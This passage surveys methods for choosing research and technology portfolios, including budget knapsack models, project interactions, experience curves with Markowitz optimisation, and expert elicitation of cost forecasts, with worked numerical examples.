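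Their method considers the projects one at a time and keeps a list of combinations that could still be the best. It removes any combination that exceeds a budget, or that costs at least as much as another in every year without being worth more. With a single budget of 10, the list starts with "nothing" and A. Project B adds only B alone, since A and B together cost too much. Project C adds B and C together, but C alone is removed because B costs the same and is worth more. Four of the eight possible combinations remain.

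A second test shortens the list further. After considering A and B, the planner can discard the option of choosing neither, because adding C would raise its value to only 9.5, while A alone is worth 13. Weingartner and Ness solved problems with as many as 105 items, using figures from industry. The order in which the computer considered the projects greatly affected the time and memory needed, so the user watched the calculation at a terminal and changed the order when the list grew too long.

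They also cautioned that many budget limits are somewhat flexible, and that a model that allows fractions of projects may suit those cases better. *Discrete Dynamic Programming and Capital Allocation* later extended the method to borrowing, lending and delayed spending. If the funder in the example can start C a year late, the second year costs 2 + 3 = 5, and B and C fit again as long as there is money for a third year.

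### Adding terms for pairs of projects

Weingartner (1966), in *Capital Budgeting of Interrelated Projects*, surveyed ways to handle projects that exclude or depend on one another, which he considered an important and neglected problem. The simplest way is to add a term for each pair:

maximize Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ sᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 only if the funder accepts both projects, and sᵢⱼ is the value gained or lost by having both, positive if the projects help each other and negative if they overlap. If B and C overlap so much that s is −7, the pair is worth 12.5, and a funder with a budget of 10 should go back to A alone.

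Other relations between projects need only a constraint. The constraint x_B ≤ x_C prevents the funder from accepting B without C, which changes the best choice at a budget of 11 from A and B to A and C. The constraint x_A + x_B ≤ 1 allows at most one of A and B. Prerequisites are easy to miss in a ranking. For example, a shared test facility may rank last because it is worth nothing by itself, even though several good projects need it.

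Markowitz's objective takes the same form when each project must be funded in full or not at all. If mᵢ is a project's expected payoff and σᵢⱼ the covariance of two payoffs, then vᵢ = mᵢ − (λ/2)σᵢᵢ and sᵢⱼ = −λσᵢⱼ. But projects can affect each other's value even when there is no risk. If two teams are certain to build the same instrument, their payoffs have zero covariance, yet the second instrument may be nearly worthless.

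Pair terms make the calculation much harder. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) classes this version of the knapsack problem as NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. In practice, estimating the terms is often a bigger obstacle than computing the answer. *EnerGNN* (2026) tests a neural network on cases with 150 items in which 30 percent of the pairs interact. A funder with that many projects and interactions would have to estimate about 3,350 pair terms, which a computer can draw at random for a test.

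| Projects | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 400 | 79,800 | 10,586,800 |

A panel that spent one minute on each pair of 100 projects would need more than 80 hours. Even then, a formula with only pair terms can be badly wrong if more than two projects interact. The ten vaccine candidates in the previous section are independent, and each has a 20 percent chance of success. If the first success is worth 1 and further successes add nothing, funding all ten is worth 0.89. The chance that both candidates in a pair succeed is 0.04, so each pair term is −0.04, and the formula gives 10 × 0.2 − 45 × 0.04 = 0.2. A planner who relied on it would stop at five or six candidates, although each additional one raises the chance of at least one success.

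### Calculating the interactions instead of asking for them

A planner needs fewer estimates if they can describe what each project changes and calculate the interactions from that. Fox, Baker and Bryant (1984), in *Economic Models for R and D Project Selection*, proposed doing this with a model of how projects affect a firm's profits. Suppose a firm sells 100 units a year at a price of 10 and a cost of 6 per unit, for a profit of 400. One project would cut the unit cost to 5 and add 100 to profit. Another would raise sales to 150 units and add 200. Together they would raise profit to 5 × 150 = 750, an increase of 350 instead of the 300 found by adding their separate effects.

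The two projects together add an extra 50 even though they share no resources and neither makes the other more likely to succeed. If a third project cost as much as the two together and added 320, a firm that valued each project separately would wrongly choose the third. With 30 projects, the firm would need 60 estimates, for each project's effect on cost and on sales, and no separate terms for pairs of projects.

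Goldstein and Singer (1986), in *A Note on Economic Models for R&D Project Selection*, found several calculation errors that invalidated the example Fox and colleagues had used to show that ignoring interactions leads to wrong choices. Making a single correction produced an example that supported the claim. An example can show that such wrong choices are possible, but not how common or costly they are in real firms. The approach also needs a formula for the benefit, and a funder of basic research has nothing comparable to a firm's profit equation.

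### Boeing's dependency matrix

Boeing needed to choose among projects for improving its product development. Dickinson, Thornton and Graves (2001), in *Technology portfolio management*, argued that the available selection methods worked only if projects were independent and the company evaluated them all in the same funding cycle. Dickinson, by then at Boeing, had written his 1999 MIT thesis under the same title, advised by Thornton and Graves.

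*Technology portfolio management* uses a dependency matrix, a table of numbers for how much each project depends on the others. A table with a row and a column for every project can record dependence in each direction separately, which a single term for each pair can't. For example, a new design tool might lose most of its value without a parts database, while the database is just as useful without the tool. Thirty projects would need up to 870 entries, although most would be zero if few projects were connected.

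Dependencies matter more when a company plans several years at once. Suppose it has 6 to spend in each of two years. The database costs 4 and is worth 4. The design tool costs 6 and is worth 10 if the database is already in place, but only 2 if it is not. An unrelated project costs 6 and is worth 7.

A company that plans one year at a time will fund the unrelated project first, because it gives the most value that year. In the second year, the best remaining choice is the database, for a total value of 11. If the company plans both years together, it will fund the database first and then the tool, for a total of 14. To represent this, the model needs a separate yes-or-no decision for each project in each year, and a rule that the tool can't deliver its full value until after the database is finished. Thirty projects over four years require 120 decisions. Dickinson and colleagues warn that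 even a moderate number of interdependent projects, with only a few objectives and constraints, can become overwhelming.

*R&D Project Portfolio Analysis for the Semiconductor Industry* describes a system, built for a semiconductor company, that kept more of Markowitz's framework. Analysts first turned the judgments of senior executives and market specialists into scenarios of future revenue. An optimizer then maximized expected operating income, subject to constraints on risk, capacity and the links between products, and produced an efficient frontier. Treating a prerequisite as a constraint means the executives only have to say which product requires which, instead of estimating how much value each pair adds.

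### Learning a project's outcome by funding it

A funder usually has to pay for a research project to find out whether it works, whereas a planner will learn next year's gas price whatever plants it builds. *Optimization of R&D project portfolios under endogenous uncertainty* (Solak, Clarke and colleagues, 2010) models the first kind of uncertainty, which is called endogenous because the planner's decisions determine what is learned, and when. The model chooses projects and divides resources among them over several periods to maximize expected total discounted return.

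*Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020) models a two-year version of the problem, in which a firm can start each project in the first year, in the second or not at all. The order of projects matters because the firm learns a project's cost and return only by undertaking it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2024) adds the condition that a project started in the second year yields only a fraction of its return.

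Suppose projects D and E each cost 5 and yield 16 if they succeed. Both rely on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and both succeed if it is. Funding both at once has an expected gain of 16 − 10 = 6. The firm can instead fund D first, for an expected gain of 3, and start E only if D succeeds. If the late start reduces E's yield by 20 percent, to 12.8, E gains 12.8 − 5 = 7.8 half the time, or 3.9 on average. The total expected gain is 6.9, so waiting is better.

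If D and E were independent, the firm would learn nothing about E from D's result. Waiting would cut E's expected gain from 3 to 1.4, so the firm should start both at once. Markowitz's formula treats correlation between D and E only as a risk, but a firm that can wait also learns from it. The two models describe each project's return through a few risk factors that affect many projects, so the firm can also learn from one project's result about others exposed to the same factors. With 30 projects and four factors, the firm needs 120 numbers to describe these links, compared with 435 correlations.

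The calculation grows very quickly because each added yes-or-no project doubles the number of possible combinations of outcomes, and ten projects already have 1,024. The plan also can't use information the firm doesn't yet have. If two combinations differ only in whether E works and the firm hasn't funded E, its decisions must be the same in both. Solak and colleagues solve the problem for random samples of outcomes instead of all of them. Christian and Cremaschi, who work on drug pipelines, say the growth in computation often keeps such models from being used on problems of realistic size. Their algorithm saved a significant amount of memory on four pipeline problems.

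### Public calls with thousands of proposals

A national science foundation receives too many proposals for such detailed models. Litvinchev, López Irarragorri and colleagues (2008), in *Using MILP Tools to Study R&D Portfolio Selection Model for Large Instances*, designed an integer program that can handle large numbers of proposals. Each proposal has an impact score, a requested amount and the minimum it needs to go ahead. The agency can give it nothing or any amount between the minimum and the request. The agency can also set a minimum and maximum budget for each discipline.

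Litvinchev and colleagues assume that a project achieves half its score with its minimum funding, and that the score then rises linearly to its full value at the requested amount. If a project's minimum is less than half its request, it therefore achieves more per unit of money at the minimum than at full funding, so the optimizer tends to give many projects small grants. If the minimum is more than half, full funding is more efficient. Real projects probably differ in how much they lose from a budget cut, but the model assumes that all of them achieve half their score at the minimum.

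They solved cases with up to 25,000 proposals in under 20 seconds each. Because the scores are rough, they also let the agency balance total impact against the number of funded projects. In a case with 40 proposals, the portfolio with the highest impact funded 28 projects and scored 156.6. Giving weight to the number of projects raised it to 30 and lowered the score only slightly, to 154.7.

Litvinchev and colleagues could solve such large cases partly because they left out the terms for pairs of proposals, which would number 312 million for 25,000 proposals. They say public research projects are typically independent or nearly so, but this is doubtful for proposals that use similar methods, like P and Q in Buzzacchi's example.

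They also point out that changing the weights on two objectives may not reveal every efficient portfolio. Suppose one portfolio has a score of 20 and contains 10 projects, a second has a score of 14 and contains 14 projects, and a third has a score of 10 and contains 20 projects. Neither of the other two beats the second on both measures, but no choice of weights selects it, because the first or the third always has a higher weighted sum. The same can happen with expected return and variance when projects cannot be split. An agency that tries every value of λ can miss efficient portfolios that it would find by setting a ceiling on variance.

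Agencies must also allow for projects that stop after winning a grant, which is the subject of *Public R&D project portfolio selection problem with cancellations*. Suppose an agency has money for 100 equal grants, and each funded project has a 10 percent chance of cancelling before it spends anything. If the agency awards 100 grants, it will spend 90 percent of its budget on average. If it awards 105, the average rises to 94.5 percent, with only a 1.7 percent chance of exceeding the budget. This calculation assumes that projects cancel independently. If companies tend to drop out together in a recession, fewer will cancel in good years, and the agency will overspend more often.

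### When the extra detail is worth the effort

Most studies of project selection ignore interactions or consider only those that make a project impossible, according to *Bounds in Tree-Based Approaches to Generate Project Portfolios*. In *When to Consider Synergies In Project Portfolio Decisions*, Keisler (2005) compared the profit from assessing each project in isolation with the profit from identifying every synergy. He also tried intermediate strategies, such as looking only for shared costs or adding a rough allowance for unidentified synergies. He found that the circumstances determined whether a minimal, moderate or major effort to identify synergies was justified.

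In the example with B and C, the overlap of −7 is large, but a funder who overlooked it would lose only 0.5 by choosing B and C, worth 12.5, instead of A, worth 13. An interaction affects the result only if it changes the choice, and the loss is then the difference in value between the two portfolios. An overlap of −6 would not change the choice, while overlooking one of −9 would lose the funder 2.5.

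Limits on splitting projects and rules about prerequisites are easy to include, because they require few new estimates and most managers already know them. Terms for how pairs of projects interact take more work to estimate, so a funder might first ask reviewers which projects would clearly help or duplicate each other, and estimate terms only for those pairs. It can then check whether the best portfolio changes when it doubles or halves each term.

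*Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection* offers some evidence on whether optimization helps. It applied four models to planning data from thirty actual projects and compared their portfolios with a pro rata split, management's own allocations, and the allocation that would have been best given which projects succeeded or failed. It concluded that the models could be effective aids if managers used them at the right stage of a project's life, and that the choice of model should depend on the manager's objectives.

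## When spending on a technology improves it

Markowitz assumed that the return on an investment doesn't depend on its size. Diminishing returns in research violate this assumption and give a funder a reason to spread money. Technologies built in large numbers often violate it in the opposite direction, because producers learn from making them. Each purchase lowers the cost of later ones, so a buyer may do best by concentrating on one technology. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) analyzes how this learning affects mean-variance optimization.

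### Wright's law

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as manufacturers gained experience. According to what is now called Wright's law, or the experience curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. If a technology costs c₀ after z₀ units, its cost after z units is

c = c₀ (z₀/z)^α

The exponent α sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, and at that rate cumulative production must rise 8.6-fold to halve the cost. Way and colleagues cite a review in which most learning rates were between 5 and 40 percent, which correspond to exponents of about 0.07 to 0.7.

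MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* describes a test of several formulas on cost and production data from 62 industries. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, fitted best, and Moore's law, under which they fall by a fixed percentage each year, came close. The two are hard to tell apart because they can both fit the same costs when production grows at a steady rate. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that extra production lowered costs, which is what matters to someone deciding where to spend.

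Some technologies don't follow the law. Minerals and fossil fuels have exponents close to zero. Nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, although South Korea lowered its costs.

### Two technologies that compete for the same demand

Way and colleagues consider a planner who must buy K units in total from two technologies, A and B, which serve the same purpose equally well. If the planner buys q units of a technology, its unit cost becomes

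c₁ = c₀ (z₀/(z₀ + q))^α × e^η

The shock η is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It represents everything that makes costs higher or lower than Wright's law predicts. The shocks to A and B are independent. The planner chooses how much to buy of each in order to

minimize E[total cost] + λ Var[total cost]

This is Markowitz's objective with cost in place of return. The risk aversion λ multiplies the whole variance instead of half of it, so λ = 0.25 here corresponds to λ = 0.5 in the earlier formula.

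In their main example, producers have made 1 unit of each technology so far, both cost 2 per unit, and the planner needs 2 more units. Technology A has an exponent of 0.5 and a shock with σ = 1.0. Technology B is slightly riskier, with σ = 1.1. The table applies their formulas with λ = 0.25, and the planner wants the lowest score. The last three columns give the scores for three values of B's exponent.

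| Share bought from A | Expected cost (exponent 0.71) | Standard deviation (exponent 0.71) | Score, exponent 0.70 | Score, exponent 0.71 | Score, exponent 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.81 | 4.99 | 10.04 | 10.04 | 10.04 |
| 80% | 4.43 | 4.64 | 9.82 | 9.81 | 9.80 |
| 50% | 4.57 | 4.60 | 9.91 | 9.86 | 9.80 |
| 20% | 4.09 | 4.79 | 9.95 | 9.82 | 9.70 |
| 0% | 3.36 | 5.15 | 10.18 | 9.99 | 9.81 |

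An even split has the highest expected cost, because neither technology gets enough orders to become cheap. It also has the lowest standard deviation, because the two shocks partly cancel out. The planner's risk aversion determines which effect matters more, and the best allocation can take three forms.

A planner who doesn't care about risk (λ = 0) should buy only A if B's exponent is below about 0.6 and only B if it is above. B needs a higher exponent than A to be the better choice because its larger shocks raise its average cost. A shock multiplies the cost, so a bad one adds more than an equally large good one saves.

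If the planner is very averse to risk, the best mix is balanced and changes gradually with the inputs. With λ = 1, raising B's exponent from 0.70 to 0.72 lowers the best share of A from about 65 to 59 percent.

Between these cases, two very different portfolios can be almost equally good. At an exponent of 0.71, buying mostly A or mostly B gives nearly the same score, and an even split scores worse than either. A small rise in B's exponent past the switching point moves the best portfolio from about 80 percent A to about 20 percent A. The exponents in the table correspond to learning rates of only 38.4 to 39.3 percent, and nobody can measure a young technology's learning rate that precisely.

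Way and colleagues warn that an error in an input could therefore lead a planner to a mix far from the best one. But the immediate loss would be small. A planner who buys 80 percent A when B's exponent is really 0.72 gets a score of 9.80 instead of 9.70, about 1 percent worse. The choice has larger consequences later, because the neglected technology will still be immature at the next decision. The single-period score leaves this out.

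Learning can also split the efficient frontier in two. If B's exponent is 0.65, the best portfolio jumps from all B to all A when λ reaches about 0.04, and it includes some B again only at higher values of λ. One piece of the frontier is therefore B alone, and the other is mostly A.

### When the ordinary Markowitz result returns

If both learning exponents are zero, spending has no effect on unit costs. The score is then a quadratic function of the shares, as in Markowitz's model, and has only one lowest point. With the other inputs from the example, the planner should buy 64 percent of the units from A. The best share can still be sensitive to errors in the inputs, but it no longer jumps between distant values.

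The same happens if future demand is small compared with past production. For a purchase q that is much smaller than z₀,

(1 + q/z₀)^(−α) ≈ 1 − αq/z₀

If producers had already made 200 units of A instead of 1, buying 2 more would cut its cost by only half a percent, compared with 42 percent in the example. Mature technologies therefore behave much like shares. This helps justify the European studies that treated old coal and gas plants as securities, but treating wind turbines in 2000 the same way is harder to justify because the technology was much newer.

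### Lock-in

Economists call it lock-in when a technology stays dominant because people have already used it so much, even though another could have become better. In 1989, W. Brian Arthur described how this can happen by chance. If an inferior technology attracts more early buyers, it improves faster and may keep its lead forever.

Way and colleagues call a planner locked in when a fast-learning technology isn't worth buying at current demand but would be at higher demand. They illustrate this with a mature technology A, which costs 1 per unit after 100 units and has an exponent of 0.15, and a new technology B, which costs 2 per unit after 1 unit and has an exponent of 0.2. Both have small shocks, with σ = 0.1.

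A buyer who needs 10 units should choose A, which would cost about 0.99 per unit, compared with 1.24 for B. If ten such buyers planned together, they would need 100 units, and B would cost 0.79 per unit, compared with 0.90 for A. A government can therefore have good reason to buy an expensive new technology even if no single customer does. A risk-neutral planner should choose B only if total demand exceeds about 40 units. Greater risk aversion can justify buying some B at lower demand, but below about 20 units only A is worth buying.

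The discount rate matters too, because the buyer pays for B's learning now and benefits later. Way and colleagues study two periods, with 30 units needed in each. At low risk aversion, the best plan is to buy only B in both periods if the discount rate is 0.1 per period, and only A if it is 1.0. If a period lasts 35 years, these rates are about 0.3 and 2.9 percent a year. Governments commonly use rates within this range, so a disagreement about the discount rate can change which technology is better to buy.

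Testing both technologies doesn't always prevent lock-in. Way and colleagues recount a 1991 result by Robin Cowan, who studied a planner choosing one of two technologies in each period. Even with the best possible strategy, the planner eventually settles on one technology, and early bad luck can make it the wrong one.

### The value of combining ideas

Concentrating spending has another drawback, which the experience curve omits. Many inventions combine existing technologies, as the hybrid car combines a petrol engine with an electric motor. If a funder abandons one line of work, nobody may develop it far enough to combine it with another. In *Optimal diversity*, van den Bergh (2008) argued that this "recombinant innovation" makes variety valuable for long-term efficiency.

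Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013), in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*, turned the argument into a formula. A funder puts a share w of its money into one parent technology and the rest into another. The chance that a third technology emerges is proportional to 4w(1 − w), which is highest for an even split and zero if one parent gets everything. The total benefit, compared with putting all the money into one parent, is

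w^s + (1 − w)^s + C^s w^s (1 − w)^s

The number s measures returns to scale, so if s = 1.2, doubling the money spent on a technology multiplies its value by about 2.3. C measures the importance of recombination and depends on how easily the two parent technologies combine and how much money the funder has set aside for the third technology.

With s = 1.2 and no recombination (C = 0), an even split is worth 0.87, or 13 percent less than concentration. With C = 1 it is worth 1.06, which makes splitting the better choice. If C stays at 1, the two strategies are equally good at about s = 1.27, and at s = 1.5 the even split is worth only 0.83. If the chance of recombination also grows with the total money invested in the parents, splitting is worthwhile only when the funder plans far enough ahead, and the funder must plan further ahead when returns to scale are stronger.

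This result depends heavily on the money for the third technology being separate. C = 1 requires a reserve at least a quarter as large as the parents' combined budget, and a funder that concentrates on one parent gets no benefit from that reserve. If it could spend the reserve on the parent instead, the benefit at s = 1.2 would be 1.25^1.2 = 1.31, more than the 1.06 from splitting. In this version of the model, a funder that can move all of its money never gains by splitting if s is 1 or more, because the expected investment in a successful combination can't exceed the money set aside for it. The case for splitting is stronger if the combined technology has higher returns to scale than its parents. Zeppini and van den Bergh show that an even split is then best in the long run.

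Their formula adds up the values of all three technologies. A funder who benefits only from the best one has more reason to concentrate spending, even if returns diminish. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) shows this for someone learning several skills. If skill grows with the square root of practice, four hours spread over four skills give a total of 4 and a best skill of 1, while four hours on one skill give a total of 2 and a best skill of 2. For such learning curves, the paper finds that the best plan switches directly from an equal split to a single skill as the best result becomes more important.

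### Untested assumptions and the available data

Way and colleagues present their model as theoretical and don't apply it to real technologies. It covers only two technologies, which are perfect substitutes, and they expect a version with more to have many competing solutions and be difficult to optimize. Their main example is also extreme. Its exponent of 0.71 is at the top of the range they cite from past studies, and a shock of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the cost of A by 2.7. The large jump in the best portfolio is therefore worth checking for but shouldn't be expected in every budget.

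They mostly assume that shocks are uncorrelated. In their one case with correlated shocks, a positive correlation makes the best portfolio more concentrated, as it would for shares, and a correlation of −0.1 removes the second solution. The model has no spillovers, so buying A never makes B cheaper. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) show how much this assumption can matter by comparing two types of electrolyser, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). Electrolysers use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

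If the cost of each type of machine falls only with its own production, halving the cost of the PEM stack, the machine's core, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $3 billion of spending. If PEM and alkaline machines share one experience curve, it takes about $60 billion. The shared curve starts from 24 gigawatts of existing capacity, almost all of it alkaline, so each doubling requires much more new production than if PEM starts from its own 1 gigawatt. Atouife and Jenkins consider both assumptions defensible and think the truth probably lies in between. Which assumption is right also affects how a planner should divide the money, since splitting it between the two types slows learning much less if each benefits from the other's experience.

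The random shocks in the model have some empirical support. Way and colleagues cite a test on 51 technologies, by their co-author François Lafond and others, in which this type of model predicted the size of its own forecasting errors reasonably well. The test supports the cost forecasts but doesn't evaluate the portfolios planners would choose with them.

Baumgärtner's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (2025), later applies this kind of model to the choice between battery-electric and combustion cars. It lets the investor revise the plan as costs change, which Way and colleagues' two-period model does not. Baumgärtner finds that investing in combustion cars is no longer the cheapest strategy if discount rates are low and switching costs negligible. At discount rates above 2 percent, electric cars need continued policy support to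 reach that point. The result confirms that the discount rate can decide the choice in a realistic case. Because it concerns future investment, it can't yet show whether planners who follow such a model do better than those who divide their money evenly.

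## Asking experts for success probabilities and correlations

Fuel prices and experience curves come from records of past costs. Most research projects have no such record, so a funder has to ask experts to estimate the projects' expected returns, variances and correlations. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this, in which specialists state their judgments as probabilities. Analysts developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for decisions about extreme events, such as whether to seed hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them.

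Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues explain in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* why energy planners adopted expert elicitation. Experts can take account of unpublished results, judge technologies that nobody has built in large numbers, and anticipate breaks from past trends. The cost of Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, for example, fell much faster after 1985 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too pessimistic.

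### How an elicitation works

The organizers first choose experts, usually from universities, government and industry. They then define the quantity the experts will estimate. The definition must pass what decision analysts call the clarity test, meaning that once the date arrives, everyone can agree on what the answer was. "Good car batteries by 2030" fails the test, while "the average price of a battery pack per kilowatt-hour in 2030, in 2010 dollars" passes. For a yes-or-no project, the organizers must write down what counts as success.

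Engineers can readily estimate a detailed quantity, such as the price of the inverter in a solar installation, but a planner may need dozens of such estimates. The overall cost of solar electricity is more useful to the planner but harder for any one person to judge, because it depends on economics as well as engineering.

Experts' estimates can guide a research budget only if the experts know what level of funding to assume. Verdolini and colleagues count 21 studies that specified the level of public research spending and five that did not. In those five, each expert had to guess future budgets and average over them, so the estimates can't show what additional money would achieve.

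Organizers can ask experts for percentiles, such as the cost that a technology has only a 10 percent chance of beating, or they can name a cost and ask for the probability that the technology will reach it. Among the studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 46 percent asked only for percentiles, 36 percent only for probabilities, and 18 percent for both. Asking for both takes more of the experts' time but exposes inconsistent answers.

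To use Markowitz's formula, a planner must turn the percentiles into a mean and a variance. A common approximation gives the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If an expert estimates these as costs of 1, 2 and 4, the mean is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.3. The variance, calculated with the same weights, is 1.41.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts are well calibrated if events to which they assign a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Most people are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow, especially for difficult questions, which makes the calculated variance much too small. Suppose costs are normally distributed and fall outside an expert's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile 40 percent of the time instead of 20. The true variance is then 2.3 times the one calculated from the expert's answers.

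People become better calibrated if they make similar judgments repeatedly and learn the result each time. An engineer who estimated in 2010 what nuclear power would cost in 2030 got no such practice, so organizers instead warn experts about overconfidence, test the questions on a few of them beforehand, and show all the experts graphs of their answers. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends asking for written reasons, which make it easier to spot an expert who has stayed too close to the first number that came to mind.

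Talking to the experts also seems to help limit overconfidence. In *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations*, a study of the future efficiency of gas turbines, Bistline (2013) concluded that face-to-face interviews may be important for this, particularly for extreme outcomes. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, specialists on New Zealand's bays gave wider ranges after a workshop than before it. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) briefed some forecasters on policy and social influences, and these forecasters gave wider ranges than the others. Wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the eventual value more often, and for most technologies this takes years to check.

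Finally, the organizers decide whether to combine the answers. Averaging percentiles can hide disagreement. If one expert's range for a cost is 1 to 2 and another's is 3 to 4, the average range is 2 to 3, which is no wider than either and contains only costs that both consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a range from a little above 1 to a little below 4. A funder can also keep the answers separate and look for a portfolio that does well under all of them.

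### Three programmes of energy surveys

Much of the data on energy technologies comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard, and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM) in Italy. Erin Baker's group at Amherst published surveys from 2008 on, covering nuclear and solar power, bioelectricity, biofuels, carbon capture and vehicles. The other two groups each ran six surveys between 2009 and 2011, which they describe in *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy*. Chan and Anadon used the Harvard answers to calculate the American energy research budget.

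| | Harvard | FEEM |
|---|---|---|
| Budget the experts considered | US Department of Energy | European Union |
| By mail | Bioenergy, grid storage, fossil fuels with carbon capture, vehicles | None |
| Online | Nuclear, solar | Nuclear, carbon capture |
| In person | None | Car batteries, bioelectricity, biofuels, solar |
| Usual question | Costs and performance of components in 2030 | Overall cost in 2030 |

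Each group spent three to five months writing and testing its questions. Harvard's mail surveys included a game board and 100 poker chips, each worth 1 percent of the budget the expert recommended. The experts divided the chips among technologies and stages of work, from basic research to demonstration plants. FEEM asked for percentiles and later for probabilities under the same budgets, to check whether the answers agreed.

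The two groups gave American and European nuclear experts nearly identical online surveys, then brought some of them together for a day and a half. These experts discussed how they had understood the questions and could then change their answers privately, which made it easier to revise them without giving in to the group.

The Harvard experts disagreed widely about how fast the cost of solar modules would fall between 2010 and 2030. Anadón, Baker and Bosetti calculated in *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions* that the experts' forecasts implied declines of 0.1 to 4.7 percent a year, or 2 to 62 percent over the 20 years. Historically, the average rate over any 20-year period was between 2.7 and 4.6 percent. The most optimistic expert therefore expected costs to fall at about the fastest past rate, while the most pessimistic expected almost no decline.

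Across 31 studies, experts on average thought higher research spending would cut costs by more than half between 2010 and 2030. Some gave a small chance to a fall of about 10 percent a year, or 88 percent over the 20 years. A planner who uses only the average answers overlooks these possible breakthroughs. The median forecasts for nuclear power and biofuels resembled past trends, while those for bioelectricity were more pessimistic.

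Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, examined which experts were more confident, meaning that they gave narrower ranges. The effects varied by technology, but in general experts from companies were more confident than those from universities and government, and Europeans were more confident than Americans. In surveys on carbon capture, experts interviewed in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best cases than those who answered by mail or online.

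The choice of panel can therefore affect a mean-variance portfolio. If the panel on one technology comes mostly from industry and the panel on another mostly from universities, the first technology will tend to look safer even if the two are equally risky. Nemet and colleagues also found that experts became less certain about costs when they assumed higher research spending. This makes sense because extra money can make a breakthrough possible without guaranteeing it, but it means the variance depends on the budget the planner is trying to choose.

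### Checking the forecasts against actual costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested earlier forecasts from experts and from four statistical models against costs observed in 2019. The forecasts covered six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and alkaline and PEM electrolysers. The models used only past data and followed either Wright's law or Moore's law.

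A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the actual cost 90 percent of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six technologies, the median forecasts of both experts and models were higher than the costs observed in 2019.

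Meng and colleagues do not conclude that models generally forecast better than experts. The forecasts covered ten years at most, and six technologies are a small sample. The six results are also not independent, since climate policies and market changes affected much of the energy sector at once. For a portfolio planner, this is a warning about correlations as well as costs, because one development that few forecasters had allowed for made most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

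Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared the forecasts from their 2015 survey of wind power experts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28 to 36 percent for onshore wind and 28 to 49 percent for offshore wind. The median expert had expected much smaller falls, even in a low-cost scenario, where costs had only a 10 percent chance of being lower still. Cheaper loans and steel, which the experts had been told to ignore, explain only a small part of the gap for onshore wind.

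Wiser and colleagues doubt that a statistical model would have done better than the experts. Onshore wind costs fell by 35 to 46 percent for each doubling of cumulative capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so extending the old trend would have missed by as much as the median expert did. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' results, because a model's central forecast can miss by as much as the experts' while its range still contains the actual cost.

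The most accurate experts in the wind survey had broad knowledge of whole wind systems or several regions, or belonged to a group of leading specialists on offshore wind. They also gave wider ranges and lower costs than the others. But costs fell unusually fast in those five years, which favored optimists, so the result doesn't show that a funder should trust optimists elsewhere. In 2020, Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 group had predicted. The new survey required experts to estimate current costs themselves, because the figure provided in the 2015 survey might have influenced the answers.

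Some experts may have kept bold forecasts to themselves. In an interview with Quartz, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast.

A newer method avoids asking experts for costs. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex each component's design is and how much it must be customized, then applied the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected costs overlapped with the actual ones by 83 to 100 percent. This is encouraging, but they made the comparison after the costs were known, and wide ranges overlap easily. The method also predicts the effect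 of producing more units, whereas a research funder wants to know the effect of spending more on research.

### Experts with something to gain

Wind experts underestimated their own technology's progress, although one might expect people promoting a technology to overestimate it. Forecasts for nuclear power were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. They list vested interest among the possible causes of bias, along with herding and reliance on the same information.

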